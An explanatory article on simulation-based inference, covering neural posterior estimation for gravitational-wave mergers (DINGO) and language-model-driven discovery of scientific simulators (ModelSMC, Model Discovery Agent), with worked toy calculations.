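Two black holes orbiting each other lose energy by giving off gravitational waves. They move closer together and orbit faster, so the waves strengthen and rise in frequency until the black holes merge. Physicists call this rising signal a chirp. In the two LIGO detectors in the United States, a chirp changes the length of a four-kilometer tunnel by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

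The speed of the rise depends mainly on one combination of the two masses, the chirp mass:

M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

To a good approximation, a signal that has reached the frequency f will end after the time

t = (5/256) (GM_c/c³)^(−5/3) (πf)^(−8/3)

A pair of black holes of 30 solar masses each has a chirp mass of 26.1 solar masses, and its signal lasts 0.95 seconds after it reaches 20 hertz. A pair with 45 and 20.6 solar masses has the same chirp mass and therefore nearly the same chirp. Smaller effects late in the signal help distinguish the two pairs, but noise often hides these effects.

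Black holes that spin in the same direction as they orbit take slightly longer to merge. If the spins are tilted relative to the orbit, the plane of the orbit wobbles, and the signal gets alternately stronger and weaker. A distant merger gives a weak signal, but so does a closer one seen from the side. The expansion of the universe also stretches the waves as they travel. If it stretches them by 10 percent, a black hole of 30 solar masses looks like one of 33.

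Researchers work out a source's position in the sky mostly from when its signal arrives at each detector. The LIGO detectors are about 3,000 kilometers apart, so a signal can reach one up to 10 milliseconds before the other. A given delay fits a ring of directions, and a third detector, such as Virgo in Italy, narrows the possibilities.

A full description of a merger has 15 parameters: the two masses, six numbers for the spins, two for the position in the sky, the distance, two angles for the orientation, and the time and phase of the merger. Many combinations fit a noisy recording, so physicists look for the posterior, the probability of each combination given the data.

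### Why the usual methods take days

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for the parameters θ and the recording d:

p(θ|d) = p(d|θ) p(θ) / p(d)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of the parameters before the measurement. The likelihood p(d|θ) is the probability that a merger with these parameters, plus detector noise, would have produced this recording. The evidence p(d) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

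The likelihood is fairly easy to calculate for a single set of parameters. A physicist simulates the signal, subtracts it from the recording and checks whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. But trying every combination of ten values for each of 15 parameters would require 10¹⁵ simulated signals, which would take about 32,000 years at a thousand per second.

Standard methods therefore concentrate on the promising regions. One such method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a kind of random walk. The program changes the parameters a little, simulates the new signal, and tends to accept the change if the fit improves. After enough steps, the parameter values it has visited are distributed like the posterior. But neighboring steps resemble each other, so the program needs many steps to get one independent sample.

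*Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that 10,000 independent samples typically require millions of simulated signals and take hours to months. If each signal takes a tenth of a second to simulate, ten million take 11.6 days. The steps of a walk must also be taken in order, so adding processors gives only a limited speedup. The whole search must be repeated for each new merger.

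### Learning from simulated mergers

Simulation-based inference shifts computation to before the measurement. Researchers draw parameters from the prior, simulate the signal for each draw, add noise, and train a network to infer the parameters from the noisy data. When the network returns a posterior directly, the method is called neural posterior estimation.

As a toy example of the steps, suppose only the chirp mass is unknown, and every value between 22 and 34 solar masses is equally likely beforehand. The only measurement is how long the signal lasts above 20 hertz, with a typical random error of 0.04 seconds. A researcher draws six chirp masses, calculates their signal durations with the formula above, and adds a random error to each.

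| Chirp mass drawn | Exact duration (s) | Random error (s) | Simulated measurement (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.10 | +0.04 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 1.03 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| 27 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.95 |
| 28 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.71 |

The "network" here has three adjustable numbers. For any measured duration, it returns a bell curve over the chirp mass, written q(θ|d). Two numbers determine how the curve's center depends on the duration, and the third is the curve's width. Training finds the values that minimize the average of −ln q(θ|d) over the six simulations, so that the curves give high probability to the masses that were drawn. The best values put the center at 42.8 − 17.1 × duration and the width at 0.86.

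Now a real signal arrives and lasts 0.90 seconds. The curve is centered at 27.4 solar masses, and the chirp mass has a 90 percent probability of being between 26.0 and 28.8. Calculating this range takes one line of arithmetic and no further simulations, and the same line works for the next signal.

The curve approximates the posterior because of how the researcher chose the simulations. If there were a very large number of them, each chirp mass would appear among those with a measured duration near 0.90 seconds in proportion to its posterior probability. Six simulations and a straight line give only a rough approximation.

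Cranmer (2025), in *Inferring the average size of a raindrop with buckets and SBI*, worked through a somewhat larger example with real software. The task is to find the size of raindrops from the amounts of water in 30 buckets, without knowing how hard it is raining. Cranmer trained networks on 5,000 simulated showers and tested them on one with drops of 0.2 milliliters. A network given only the average amount of water and its spread estimated the most probable size as 0.22 milliliters, while one given all 30 amounts estimated 0.25. Cranmer suggested that the second network, which was less accurate despite having more information, might need more training data.

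Analyzing raw data from a merger is a much larger version of this problem. In the 2021 study, each detector supplied 24,096 numbers. Dax and colleagues therefore trained one network to compress the data from all the detectors to 128 numbers, and a second to turn those into a posterior.

The second network, a normalizing flow, can produce distributions far more complicated than a bell curve. It starts with random numbers from a simple bell-shaped distribution, then stretches and bends them by amounts that depend on the recording. Each result is one possible set of parameters. Because every step is reversible, the network can also calculate the probability it assigns to any given set.

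### Eight mergers, 20 seconds each

Dax and colleagues trained the networks on five million simulated signals, which took about ten days on one graphics processor. They also gave the networks a measurement of the detector noise around the time of each event. Earlier networks worked only for the noise level they were trained on, so researchers had to retrain them for each new merger.

People wrote the simulator that DINGO uses. Physicists had developed its formulas over many years from Einstein's equations, partly by solving those equations on supercomputers and partly by fitting curves to the solutions. DINGO estimates the simulator's parameters but cannot change its physics. In Macke's more recent work, language models write the simulators.

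The researchers first tested the network on 1,000 simulated signals with known parameters. If the posteriors are right, the true value should fall within the 50 percent range half the time, within the 90 percent range nine times out of ten, and so on. The results passed this test.

They then analyzed the eight real mergers in the first LIGO–Virgo catalog in which both black holes had more than 10 solar masses. Drawing 50,000 samples took about 20 seconds per merger, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the standard program, LALInference.

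They compared the results using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. DINGO and LALInference differed by 0.0009 on average, close to the 0.0007 difference between two runs of LALInference with different random numbers. For one merger, GW170104, DINGO's distribution for the masses was visibly flatter, though the 90 percent ranges agreed well. Switching to another simulator that physicists consider equally reasonable changes the results by about 0.02, so the network introduced much less error than the choice of simulator.

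Macke's co-authors were Maximilian Dax, Stephen Green, Jonathan Gair, Alessandra Buonanno and Bernhard Schölkopf. Gair and Buonanno work at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam. Macke specializes in the statistical method, which he applies mostly in neuroscience. When Macke joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, its scientific director, Schölkopf, called him "a key contributor to simulation-based inference".

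### How weights correct the network

Agreement on eight mergers did not guarantee a correct answer for the ninth, and running LALInference every time to find out would have made the network pointless. A year later the group published a cheaper check. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, gave each of the network's samples a weight:

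w = p(d|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|d)

The numerator is proportional to the true posterior, and the denominator is the network's estimate of it. A sample's weight is therefore small if that estimate is too high and large if it is too low.

In the toy example, suppose five draws from the bell curve give chirp masses of 26, 27, 27, 28 and 29. The prior is the same for all of them, so we can leave it out. The table gives the likelihood and the network's estimate, each relative to its highest value.

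| Chirp mass | Likelihood | Network's estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.300 | 0.244 | 1.23 |
| 27 | 0.996 | 0.877 | 1.14 |
| 28 | 0.462 | 0.807 | 0.57 |
| 29 | 0.050 | 0.190 | 0.26 |

The straight line had made heavy black holes look too probable, so weighting the five draws lowers their average from 27.4 to 27.0.

The weights also measure how well the network did. The effective number of samples is

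n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is 4.2 in this case. Dividing by the five actual samples gives an efficiency of 84 percent. If the network had been perfect, all the weights would be equal and the efficiency would be 100 percent. If it had been badly wrong, one lucky sample would have nearly all the weight.

This check is possible because physicists can write down the likelihood for a merger. Researchers in many other sciences can't write down a likelihood, which is the usual reason for using simulation-based inference, but for mergers the main reason is speed. Computing the weights requires one new simulated signal per sample, but the samples are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

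Dax and colleagues analyzed 42 mergers with two simulators. With the faster one, drawing 100,000 samples usually took less than an hour per merger, and the median efficiency was 10.9 percent. With the slower, more detailed one, it took about 10 hours, and the median efficiency was 4.4 percent. Standard methods would have needed several months per merger with the slower simulator. The researchers say the efficiency of standard methods is often a hundred times lower than theirs.

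For the merger GW151012, the network's initial estimate of the chirp mass differed from LALInference's by 0.053 on the scale described above. After weighting, no parameter differed by more than 0.0022.

The efficiency also revealed failures. For GW200129, it was at most 0.4 percent. That recording contains a glitch, a short burst of noise from the detector, and the orbit may wobble too strongly for either simulator. The efficiency was about 0.1 percent at best for GW200322, which may not be a merger. When the researchers ran the method on a glitch without any signal, the efficiency was 0.001 percent, or one effective sample in 100,000. It was 0.01 percent for data they had deliberately altered to mislead the network. A low efficiency does not identify the cause, but researchers can use it to find results that need another look.

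A high efficiency is less informative because if the network never proposes a region of the posterior, there are no samples there to weight. Training makes this unlikely by heavily penalizing a network that gives almost no probability to the true parameters. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review that also covers gravitational waves, adds that a finite set of weighted samples is not the same as independent samples from the exact posterior.

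The weights cannot correct errors in the likelihood either. Three years after the 2022 study, members of the group reported that it had used a wrong factor for the way the recording fades in and out at its ends, so the weights had been adjusting the results towards a slightly wrong target. They thought the mistake had probably lowered the efficiencies.

### Neutron stars and missing detectors

Neutron stars are much lighter than the black holes DINGO was built for, and their signals last much longer. Two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each take 158 seconds to merge after their signal reaches 20 hertz, compared with 0.95 seconds for the pair of black holes above. The original DINGO became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds.

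Dax, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, solved this with the formula for the chirp. A quick search gives an approximate chirp mass, which they use to calculate and cancel most of the signal's oscillations. The remaining signal changes slowly, so they can store it about 100 times more compactly. The network then estimates 17 parameters in one second, including two that describe how easily the stars deform.

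The network reproduced the published results for GW170817 and GW190425, the two neutron star mergers detected by the time the paper appeared. The fastest comparable methods needed six minutes to find the position and two hours for a full analysis. Speed matters because colliding neutron stars also give off light, and astronomers have to point telescopes at it before it fades. In 2017 they found GW170817's light 11 hours after the gravitational waves. The network can also start its analysis before the merger, using the part of the signal that has already arrived.

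Light black holes were harder to include because they often have unequal masses, which adds overtones to the signal, and the cancellation removes only the main tone. But the group did reuse one part of the method, and now stores the high frequencies of lighter black hole signals at lower resolution, as it does for neutron stars.

Each network also accepted data in only one format, so researchers had to train a new one if a detector was switched off or they wanted to leave out a noisy range of frequencies. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the type of network also used in language models such as Claude. It takes data as a sequence of short pieces, and the sequence can be any length. The team left out pieces at random during training, so the network learned to work with incomplete data.

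One such network analyzed 48 real mergers, which together needed 17 different combinations of detectors and frequencies, in less than ten minutes each. The median efficiency was 4.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for a comparable network with a fixed format. For seven mergers, Kofler and colleagues also estimated the mass and spin of the final black hole once from the early part of the signal and once from the late part. The two estimates agreed overall, as general relativity requires. The older design would have required 94 separate networks for all these analyses.

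### Oval orbits and tests of general relativity

By 2026 the method was fast enough for questions about whole populations of black holes, such as how pairs form. When two stars born together both become black holes, their orbit is almost perfectly circular by the time LIGO can detect them. Black holes that meet by chance in a crowded star cluster can still have an eccentric (oval) orbit at that point.

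In *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters*, Gupte, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 84 mergers from the first part of the detectors' fourth observing run. Macke is again a co-author. The team used DINGO for most of the mergers, taking minutes to produce the first samples and hours to compute the weights. When DINGO produced fewer than 3,000 effective samples for a merger, usually because of glitches or low masses, they switched to a standard method that takes days to weeks. They also used the standard method for some mergers with unusual frequency ranges, to avoid training more networks.

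No merger had a clearly eccentric orbit. For the strongest candidate, GW231001, the data were about 12 times as probable with an eccentric orbit as with a circular one. But given what they know about how pairs form, astronomers expect only about 6 measurably eccentric orbits for every 1,000 circular ones. Multiplying 12 by 0.006 gives odds of about 0.07, so a circular orbit is still about 14 times as likely as an eccentric one.

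Even a negative result helps narrow down where the black holes came from. If all the pairs had formed when two single black holes captured each other, the typical spread of speeds in their home clusters would have to be below 19.7 kilometers per second. The spread is roughly 20 to 200 kilometers per second in the dense clusters at the centers of galaxies, so captures there are probably not the main source of the pairs.

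The study also reexamined GW190701, one of the better candidates for an eccentric orbit in Gupte, Ramos-Buades and colleagues' *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes* (2024). A glitch overlaps this signal. When the researchers subtracted a single estimate of the glitch, the data favored an eccentric orbit by a factor of about 4,800, but that factor fell to 2.6 when they averaged over 100 plausible versions. They caution that their glitch model assumes a circular orbit, so it might absorb part of an eccentric signal.

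Other groups have adopted DINGO. Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, added six parameters that are zero if general relativity is correct. For GW150914, the first merger detected, the analysis took 38 minutes, compared with 177 hours for the standard method. For GW250114, it took 4.4 hours instead of 238. Both results agreed with those from the standard method.

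GW250114 was consistent with general relativity, but GW150914 showed a slight deviation. To find out whether noise could explain it, Su and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar signals that obey Einstein's equations. In 11.5 percent of them the deviation was at least as large, so the deviation in GW150914 is not a good reason to doubt the theory. At the speeds they measured for GW150914, 1,000 analyses in a row would take 26 days with the network and 20 years without it.

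Researchers have also adapted DINGO to signals distorted by a galaxy's gravity on their way to Earth (*Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning*, 2025) and used it to compare designs for future observatories (*Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources*, 2025). *BilbyFlow* (2026) presents a separate tool that uses the same kind of network.

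Noise remains the hardest part. DINGO's training and its weights both assume steady background noise with simple statistics, and glitches break that assumption. In principle, researchers could train a network without it by adding simulated signals to real recordings of detector noise, glitches included. The 2021 paper already named this as the long-term aim. But nobody has a simple formula for the likelihood with real noise, and exact weights can't be calculated without one. Researchers could still test such a network on signals they had added themselves, but those tests would measure its average reliability and would not show when it gets a particular merger wrong.

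## How does the Tübingen group get a language model to build scientific models?

DINGO can estimate the masses of merging black holes because physicists had already written a good simulator of gravitational waves. Many other sciences lack a simulator that good. A researcher may know most of the mechanisms in a kidney or a nerve cell but be missing one, and adjusting the parameters of the others will not make up for it.

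Macke, Gedon and Wahl therefore want AI to help write the simulator itself. Their post for Anthropic divides the work into constraining a model, building it and interpreting it. DINGO is an example of the first step. For the second, the group developed an algorithm called ModelSMC, in which a language model writes and revises a population of simulators. ModelSMC scores each simulator by how probable it makes the real measurements.

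### Splitting the bill

The post's headings compare the first two steps to splitting a bill. In an invented example, some friends order four pizzas and four drinks, and the receipt gives only the total, $60. They didn't all order the same things, so they need the individual prices to split the bill fairly. A pizza and a drink must cost $15 together, but $12 and $3 fit just as well as $10 and $5. Last week's receipt shows that two pizzas and five drinks cost $39, so a pizza must cost $12 and a drink $3.

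The friends constrained a model. They assumed its structure, that a bill is the sum of the prices, and used data to narrow down its parameters. Simulation-based inference does this for models with noise and many more unknowns.

The structure of the model is uncertain too. The restaurant may add a fixed cover charge to every bill. With a charge of $6, pizzas at $11.50 and drinks at $2, the totals again match both receipts exactly. The friends now have two models that fit perfectly but give different prices.

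Bayesian statistics can compare the two models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that randomly chosen parameters give the right totals. Suppose a pizza could cost anything from $9 to $13 and a drink anything from $1 to $5, in steps of 50 cents. Exactly one of the 81 possible combinations reproduces both receipts, so the marginal likelihood without a cover charge is 1/81. If the cover charge could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10, the second model has 810 combinations, and again only one works, so its marginal likelihood is 1/810. The simpler model's marginal likelihood is ten times higher because fewer of its combinations give the wrong totals.

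That factor of ten depends on the range assumed for the charge. If every restaurant cover charge in town is $6, the second model also gets 1/81, so the two models tie.

### A population of programs

Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, apply this kind of comparison to programs that can be hundreds of lines long. Macke and Gedon are co-authors, along with two researchers from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. Each model m is a simulator with some randomness, and its inputs include the conditions of the experiment. The researchers want to know how probable each model is given the measurements x:

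p(m|x) ∝ p(x|m) p(m)

The first factor on the right is the marginal likelihood. The second is the prior, which in this method is how likely the language model is to write that program before anyone has compared it with data.

Nobody can list all possible programs, so the group borrowed a technique called sequential Monte Carlo, the "SMC" in the algorithm's name. Engineers use it to track moving objects, for example. They start with many guesses, called particles, and weight each by how well it agrees with the latest measurement. Then they copy the guesses with high weights, drop those with low weights, and shift the remaining ones slightly. In ModelSMC, each particle is a program with a weight and written comments on its performance.

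A run starts from one initial program and a description of the task. If a few programs have nearly all the weight at the beginning of a round, the algorithm resamples by making extra copies of the heavy programs and discarding light ones. Then, in every round, it clones some programs unchanged and has the language model rewrite the others. For each rewrite, the language model receives the task description, the code of the program's recent ancestors and the comments on them. Finally, the algorithm weights the programs, and the language model writes new comments for the next round.

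Cloning saves money because a clone needs no new simulations. In the settings Wahl and colleagues compared on a nerve cell model, the chance of cloning works out to 80 percent, and a run produces about 150 new programs.

The group had credits to use Claude, and the paper's reference list includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model probably wrote most of the programs. But the method doesn't depend on it, since the results were about the same when the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for the nerve cell.

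### One round with three programs

The raw weight of a program is the product of the marginal likelihoods of all M measurements:

W = p(x₁|m) × p(x₂|m) × … × p(x_M|m)

Dividing each W by the sum over all programs gives weights w that add up to 1. The effective sample size is then

n_eff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

where N is the number of programs. It is the same measure that the DINGO researchers used for their samples, written for weights that already add up to 1.

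If three programs, A, B and C, have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so n_eff is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The three programs carry about as much information as 1.85 equally good ones. If the threshold is 2, the algorithm resamples.

To do so, it lays the weights end to end on a line of length 1. A covers 0 to 0.7, B covers 0.7 to 0.9, and C covers the rest. It then places three points on the line, one third apart, with a random starting position. If the first point is at 0.10, the others are at 0.43 and 0.77, so A is kept twice, B once and C not at all. Other starting positions would have kept C instead of B (a 30 percent chance) or produced three copies of A (10 percent).

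Suppose the algorithm clones B and one copy of A, and the language model rewrites the other copy of A as a new program, D. If D makes the data three times as probable as A does, the raw weights of A, B and D are in the ratio 7 to 2 to 21. The new weights are 0.23, 0.07 and 0.70, and n_eff is 1.82, so the next round also begins with resampling, and at least two of the three places go to D.

### Scoring a simulator without a formula

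The weights require a likelihood for each program. This likelihood usually has no formula, unlike the one for mergers, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

The algorithm first runs the simulator many times with random parameters, as in DINGO's training, but also with random experimental conditions. It records the parameters, conditions and simulated measurement from each run as a row in a table. It then gives the table to TabPFN, a neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables. TabPFN uses these rows to estimate how probable the real measurement would be for any given parameters. Averaging these estimates over many random parameters gives the marginal likelihood.

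TabPFN needs no further training for a new table, which matters because every program the language model writes is a new simulator, and training a separate network for each would be far too slow. DINGO's ten days of training made sense because its simulator stayed the same.

Even so, the method takes a lot of computation. The default for the nerve cell is 5,000 simulations per program, so 150 new programs require 750,000 simulations. When the researchers used 500 or 1,000 per program, the results were somewhat worse, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped with the default's. With 200, the ranges no longer overlapped.

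### What the consistency theorem requires

Wahl and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of ModelSMC, the weighted population of programs approaches the true posterior as the number of programs N grows, with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N. The proof assumes that the language model has some chance of writing every program that the posterior includes, and that no weight can become arbitrarily large. It also assumes that the algorithm produces each new program independently of the others after resampling, and that the likelihoods are exact.

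TabPFN only estimates the probability of each measurement, and small errors can compound when the algorithm multiplies many of these probabilities together. If TabPFN overestimates the probability of each of 20 measurements by 10 percent, the program's raw weight is almost seven times too large.

The idealized version also draws new programs from the prior, as if the language model had seen no earlier attempts. The real algorithm shows the model those attempts so that it can improve on them, which means the proof no longer applies. The search would be hopeless without this feedback.

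Clones can also make the algorithm count the same data more than once. In the example above, A had 3.5 times the weight of B. Resampling therefore tends to make about 3.5 times as many copies of A, and each copy then gets A's full weight again. In a large population of clones, A's total weight would grow to about 12 times B's after one resampling and 43 times after two, without any new data. Rewritten programs weaken the effect, but the total weight of all copies of a program can still greatly exaggerate how much better it fits, so it is safer to compare programs one by one.

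The hardest condition to check is that every program must be possible. A language model may have a tiny chance of writing almost any program, but a run allows only about 150 attempts, whereas ordinary sequential Monte Carlo uses between 100 and 100,000 particles. If the correct mechanism appears once in 10,000 attempts, a run has a 1.5 percent chance of including it. The researchers regard the theorem as a proof of concept.

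### Does a population find better models?

The first experiment left out the language model. The researchers made a list of 20 candidate models, generated data from one of them, and had the algorithm draw replacements at random from the list. In each of five such tests, the correct model soon dominated the population. Its share rose with each resampling and fell as random replacements diluted it, but stayed below about 80 percent. The selection step therefore works when the correct model is on a short list, but the difficult part of real model discovery is coming up with that model.

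The other experiments used a language model on three tasks. One used data from a known program that simulated an epidemic, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered. The other two used real measurements from a kidney and a nerve cell.

The researchers compared ModelSMC with two alternatives. The first, FunSearch+, is their modified version of FunSearch, an evolutionary method that also uses a language model to write new programs from earlier ones. FunSearch+ fits each program's parameters to the data, whereas ModelSMC averages over them. The second is ModelSMC with a single program, which the language model rewrites every round, whether or not the last version was an improvement.

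The table gives the median over ten runs of −ln p(x|m) for the best program. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 means the data are 2.7 times as probable.

| | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −48,794 | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Nerve cell | 254.6 | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Kidney | not possible | 42.9 | 36.5 |

FunSearch+ could not run on the kidney task because it handles only the programming language Python, and the kidney simulator is written in R.

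The single program had the best median on all three tasks, so Wahl and colleagues are generous in calling ModelSMC's performance comparable. For the nerve cell, the single program's lead of 12.7 means its best program made the data more than 300,000 times as probable as ModelSMC's did.

A likely reason is that a population spreads a fixed number of rewrites over many lines of descent, so each line improves less. The team's tests on the nerve cell fit this explanation. The median was 248 with 5 programs and 150 rounds, and 267 with 150 programs and 5 rounds, although the ranges overlap because there were only five runs of each. Weighting by marginal likelihood also made less difference than one might expect. The median was 256 with it and 265 with ordinary squared error, and the ranges again overlap. But the range for squared error extended to 342, so some of those runs must have gone badly.

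A population therefore needs a justification other than the quality of its best program. The researchers see its advantage in the weighted set of alternatives it produces, which lets a scientist see which mechanisms the data support and which remain possible. They test this on the kidney and the nerve cell.

### A missing hormone in the kidney

The kidneys keep blood potassium within narrow limits, and the hormone aldosterone helps by making them excrete more potassium. In 2022 Maddah and Hallow published a simulator of this system. Most of the simulator follows from known principles of how substances move through the body, but for aldosterone they chose a formula that fitted the data.

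Wahl and colleagues replaced that formula with a constant. ModelSMC then had to work out what was missing, using data from a 1972 experiment in which people followed one of four diets, with high or low potassium and high or low sodium. The data consisted of potassium and aldosterone measurements at five times for each diet, 40 numbers in all.

In every run, nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the 2022 formula. Simulations with the best programs closely followed the measured potassium and aldosterone levels. The researchers conclude that even this little data is enough to rule out broad classes of explanations.

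The repair is impressive with so little data, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The simulator had been public for years, so the language model may have recalled its aldosterone formula from training. The original formula was also itself a fit to data, so matching it is not the same as finding out how the body regulates aldosterone.

### A slow current in a nerve cell

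Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described in 1952 how a nerve cell produces its electrical spikes. In their model, the voltage V across the cell's membrane obeys

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current an experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how far the channels are open.

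The researchers started from a version with eight adjustable parameters and asked for additional channels that would make it more realistic. The data were ten voltage recordings of real cells, from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Seven numbers summarized each recording, so the algorithm had 70 numbers to work with. Two programs would therefore get the same score if they differed only in details missing from the summaries.

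Most of the successful programs added an M-type potassium current. In the equation this is another term,

− g_M p (V − E_K)

where p rises slowly while the cell is active. The longer the stimulus lasts, the more strongly this current opposes it, so the spikes come further apart. Real cells do this too, and the original version had reproduced it poorly. Some programs also added a second channel, and some corrected the voltage E_K.

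Neuroscientists already knew about the M-type current and its effect on spikes, so this is a rediscovery. Wahl and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that whether a method finds anything new depends on the application and the data, and is a separate question from whether the method is sound. That is reasonable, but they have not yet shown ModelSMC finding a mechanism that experts didn't know.

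The third step, interpretation, is to find what the programs produced by the search have in common. The ten runs on the nerve cell produced 1,445 programs. The researchers had a language model describe the added channels in about 15 percent of them, and grouped the descriptions into 11 types. They then sorted all the programs into these types and compared the weights. The M-type current ranked first in nine of the ten runs.

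The paper is inconsistent about the second channel, though. In its description of the experiment, programs that combine the M-type current with another channel are among those with high weight. In its later analysis, the M-type current has "the lowest weights" but ranks first. The later analysis most likely uses "weight" for the negative logarithm in the table above, where lower is better. If so, the M-type current does best on its own, and a second channel usually makes the score worse. Both accounts support the M-type current, but they differ on whether the data favor adding a second channel.

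### Choosing the next experiment

The friends could find out whether the restaurant has a cover charge by going back and ordering a single drink. The bill would be $3 without a cover charge and $8 with one. ModelSMC can't take new measurements like this because it works with a fixed set.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, presents a rival method that does. The Model Discovery Agent also has a language model propose models and weights them by marginal likelihood, but after each update it chooses a new experiment. Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that when part of a system is hidden, observation alone typically leaves several explanations standing. An intervention can separate them, but experiments are expensive, so the method should pick the most informative one. It looks for the experiment with the largest value of

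I = H(before) − H(after)

where H measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which model is right, and H(after) is the average uncertainty that will remain once the result is in. If the two explanations of the restaurant bill have probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11, the uncertainty is 0.44 bits. Ordering one drink removes all of it. Ordering four pizzas and four drinks again removes none, because both models predict $60. For realistic models this quantity is hard to compute, so Murphy uses an approximation based on how strongly the candidates' predictions disagree.

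The language model, GPT-5.6-Luna in the main experiments, also does less than in ModelSMC. The agent calls it only when the best current scientific model predicts too poorly, and ordinary numerical methods do the rest. The agent can drop weak candidates, which saves computing time but may remove one that would have been useful later.

The chemistry test has 57 artificial reactions. For each one, the agent has to find a formula that predicts the reaction's speed from seven quantities, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. Murphy reports that the agent learns from fewer experiments than competing methods, and gives three examples of formulas that the agent and a rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, had found after 15 measurements. A formula passes if its error is below 0.05, or roughly 5 percent.

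| True law | Error of Model Discovery Agent | Error of LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Standard enzyme reaction | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same with an inhibitor and temperature | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Fractal kinetics | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the standard reaction, the speed is kEC/(K + C), where E is the amount of enzyme, C is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and k and K are constants. Both methods found this form. When the reaction also included an inhibitor and temperature, the agent found the true law multiplied by some unnecessary factors, while the other method produced a formula with temperature raised to the power of 25.8.

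The agent failed on the third reaction. The true speed is kECᵃ, but the agent settled on kECⁿ/(Kⁿ + Cⁿ). When C is much smaller than K, the Cⁿ in the denominator hardly matters and the two formulas are almost the same. At higher concentrations they give different speeds. Fifteen measurements, twelve of which the agent had chosen itself, were not enough to correct the mistake.

Choosing experiments therefore helps with the problem of rival explanations but does not remove it. Some rivals may even predict the same result for every experiment anyone could do, so Murphy judges the method by how well it predicts new experiments, not by whether it recovers the one true mechanism. That standard is sensible for someone who wants to predict a drug's effect, but less satisfying for a biologist who wants to know which channels a cell has.

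### When several mechanisms fit equally well

Wahl and colleagues keep all the good candidate mechanisms and report their weights, because ModelSMC may not always be able to single one out. If several mechanisms have similar weights, the scientist learns that the data cannot distinguish them. A search that returned only its best program would not show this. For the nerve cell, they consider the slow current well supported and the exact combination of channels undecided.

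This is a better answer than a single program, but it only covers mechanisms that the language model has written. If none of the friends thinks of a cover charge, they will be certain that a pizza costs $12. Similarly, the kidney data exclude the rivals in the population, since none kept a substantial weight, but there may be others that the language model never proposed.

The language model also influences the result when the data can't distinguish between mechanisms. If two mechanisms have the same marginal likelihood, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, which here are the probabilities that the language model writes each one. A textbook mechanism will probably appear in many more programs than an obscure one that fits equally well, so the number of programs with an M-type current partly reflects how well known that current is. Comparing the scores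 of individual programs, as the researchers did for the nerve cell, avoids this problem as long as the obscure mechanism appears at least a few times.

Comparing the populations with the single-program runs gives more direct evidence that the populations were incomplete. On the nerve cell, a typical single-program run ended with a score 12.7 better than the best in a typical population. If such a program joined that population with the same prior as the leading program, it would get more than 99.999 percent of the two programs' combined weight. A posterior that one new program can change so much is not yet a reliable guide to how uncertain scientists should be. The conclusion about the mechanism would still hold if the better programs contain the same M-type current with better details, which may well be the case, but the scores alone can't show whether they do.

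The weighted alternatives are still useful for planning an experiment. One candidate for the second channel in the nerve cell is HCN, which opens when the voltage falls below the cell's resting level. Its effect during ordinary spikes is easy to confuse with that of other channels, but an experimenter could distinguish it by injecting a negative current for about a second. In a cell with many HCN channels, the voltage drops and then partly recovers while the current is still on, but in a cell without them it mostly stays down.
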